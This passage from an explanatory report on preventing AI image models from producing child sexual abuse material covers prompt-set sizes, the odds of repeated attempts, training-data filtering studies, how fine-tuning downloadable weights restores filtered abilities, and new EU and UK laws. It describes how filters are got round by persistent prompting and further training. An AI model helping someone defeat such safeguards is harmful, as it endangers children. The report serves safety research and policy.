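The sets of prompts would also need to be larger. If a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of prompts. That limit is about 1.6% with 193 prompts and 0.1% with around 3,000. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, a company would need roughly 850 prompts for each model.

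Failure rates for single prompts also understate the danger from a persistent user. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measure safety by the number of attempts a person needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

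If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past the filter, a user has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about a 39% chance in 100. A service that stops users after a few clear attempts is therefore much safer than one with the same filter and no limit. Developers should test the account rules together with the model and publish both results.

Kale and colleagues point out that offenders could use detailed test results to choose the weakest service. A company could reduce this risk by fixing serious weaknesses before publishing its results. Offenders already share information with each other, so withholding results mainly keeps parents, schools and regulators uninformed.

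One test before launch isn't enough. OpenAI advises developers to reassess the risks whenever a high-risk feature changes. The launch of photo editing in Grok was such a change.

### Can a developer remove the ability during training?

A model that can't make sexual pictures of children would be safer than one that relies on filters to block them. In 2024 Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published Safety by Design principles for AI developers. Their recommendations include removing pictures of children from training data that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow the principles.

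According to Kale and colleagues, companies have since reported blocking uploads of models known to produce CSAM and directing people who ask for illegal pictures to sources of help. These are the companies' own accounts, and they contain little information about how well the measures work. Platforms still tend to remove a harmful model after someone has flagged it instead of testing it first.

Developers can clean their data by avoiding websites known to host CSAM, checking pictures against lists of hashes of known CSAM, and using classifiers to find new material. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 says OpenAI uses classifiers to prevent or reduce the use of sexual content involving minors. The card doesn't say whether OpenAI also kept ordinary pictures of children apart from adult sexual content.

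Removing CSAM from the training data isn't enough, because an image model can combine things it learned from different pictures. A model trained on pictures of dragons and schoolchildren can draw a schoolchild riding a dragon. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may be able to combine the two.

Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing children from the data would prevent this. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in pictures and captions. The best found 94% of them. If a training set had a billion pictures and 5% showed children, that method would miss 3 million of those pictures.

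The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. They used a child wearing glasses as a legal substitute for CSAM. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

Filtering made it harder to generate a child with glasses, but an adversary still needed at most 12 prompts to have a high probability of getting one. The generated children also looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Filtering may therefore give young children some protection, even if the model can still depict teenagers.

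Filtering also had the side effect of making the models worse at drawing playgrounds and at producing a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother." A company that sells family picture books would notice these problems.

Kale and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with faces. They trained models on pictures of people with a particular hair colour and people with glasses, but never a person with both. The model combined glasses with blonde hair about 0.1% of the time when the data included 750 pictures of glasses, and 1.5% of the time when it included 1,000. In a tougher test of what a model could do, 64 pictures of glasses were enough for it to combine them with black hair about 9% of the time. A developer who measures only what a model tends to do may therefore badly underestimate what it can do.

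Glasses are a convenient but imperfect substitute. Adding glasses to a face may be much easier for a model than combining a child with sexual content, or much harder. Both studies also used smaller or older models than today's leading services. Their results are good evidence that incomplete cleaning can fail, but they don't show how often a current commercial model would produce CSAM.

Creţu and colleagues also studied models that generate images from text. When a user uploads a photograph of a child, a model trained on few images of children might still be able to edit it, because the child is already in the picture. Removing adult sexual content from the training data would probably protect the child better, because the model would be less able to undress anyone. A service for family photographs has little need for that ability.

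But sexual content is hard to define, and removing it has not been fully effective either. Stable Diffusion 2's developers filtered out pictures that software had scored as likely to be sexual, but researchers later found that the downloadable image model could still make explicit ones. Another team removed every picture of a person and could no longer get its model to draw people. That is much safer, but the model would be useless for a birthday card with a person on it. Data cleaning is worth doing as one layer of protection, but a company should still check requests and finished pictures.

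### Why downloadable models are harder to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. When a company keeps the weights on its own computers, every request has to pass through the company's checks. The company can also fix a weakness for all its users at once, or close an account.

A company that lets people download the weights gives up most of this control. It can't see what users ask for or recall their copies. Users can switch off a filter that comes with the model and train the model further. Creţu and colleagues found that further training could restore an ability weakened by filtering the original training data, even if that filtering had been perfect. They concluded that current methods of filtering children out of training data offer limited protection for models whose weights stay private and none for downloadable ones.

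Some researchers argue that changing a downloadable model for harmful purposes should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. No existing defence comes close to this. Some teams are trying to build models that stop working properly when someone trains them for a harmful task. Developing such a defence often requires examples of the task itself, but developers cannot legally use CSAM for this.

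Kale and colleagues consider this the most urgent area for research, because most AI-generated abuse material comes from open models. The paper comes from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, which could benefit from more spending on such research, but the IWF's evidence on offenders' tools supports the same priority.

The paper acknowledges the view that better law enforcement, education and support for victims might do more than new technical safeguards. These measures are compatible with technical safeguards, and they may be the only ones that can help with models already in circulation. A developer that hasn't yet released its model's weights should test the model without its filters and after further training, using lawful substitutes. If the model fails, the developer should keep the weights private, because it can't correct copies on other people's computers as it could an online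 service.

Websites that host downloadable models can also help. They can block known abusive models by their hashes, although this catches only exact copies.

### What does the law now demand?

The EU and the UK have both banned tools for making sexual fakes, but the laws treat general image models differently.

| Law | What it bans | Status | When it could apply to a general image editor |
|---|---|---|---|
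| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | AI systems for making CSAM or intimate images without consent, and systems without reasonable safety measures against this | Applies since 2 December 2026 | If the company hasn't taken reasonable safety measures |
| *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 99 | Making or supplying tools for fake intimate images of adults | In force since 29 June 2026 | If a reasonable person would think the company made or supplied it for that use |
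| *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying tools intended for making CSAM | Not in force by late August 2026 | Unlikely if others misuse an ordinary model |

The EU ban is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) dates to 8 July. The ban started to apply on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

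Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped lead the negotiations, called the EU's May agreement "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That describes its effect on apps sold to undress people. For an ordinary photo editor, the rule on safety measures matters more. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), a company can't put a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent nudified pictures. The rule is too new for anyone to know how strictly regulators will interpret "reasonable", but a company that had never tested its editor on photographs of people would have difficulty meeting it.

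Section 99 of the British Act carries a maximum sentence of three years. It covers online services and can make directors personally liable if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. The defence of having taken "all reasonable steps", which sounds stricter than the EU's wording, matters only if a reasonable person would think that the company made or supplied the tool for such images. Most general editors probably wouldn't meet that description unless the company advertised its editor for undressing people or kept offering it after learning that many customers used it that way.

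Section 99 doesn't directly cover fake images of children because, as the solicitor Holder explains, the legal definition requires the picture to appear to show an adult. Parliament dealt with children in section 72, which has a maximum sentence of five years but had not come into force by late August. Making the abuse image itself is already illegal. An app that undresses schoolgirls would almost certainly work on adults too, so prosecutors could often use section 99 in the meantime. A tool built only to produce pictures of young children would be harder to prosecute until section 72 starts.

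Even then, section 72 will not make every developer responsible for what users do. The Home Office says in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models to make CSAM and "will not criminalise AI developers". A company also has a defence if it did not know, or have reason to suspect, that a model it supplied had been specially adapted to make CSAM. A website that unknowingly hosts such a model isn't liable if it removes the model promptly after finding out.

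These bans cover only sexual and intimate pictures. An image editor that made a convincing ransom photograph of a kidnapped child wouldn't break any of them, although the person who sent it to the child's parents could face prosecution for other crimes. Companies can already test for that kind of failure without an authorisation or a change in the law.
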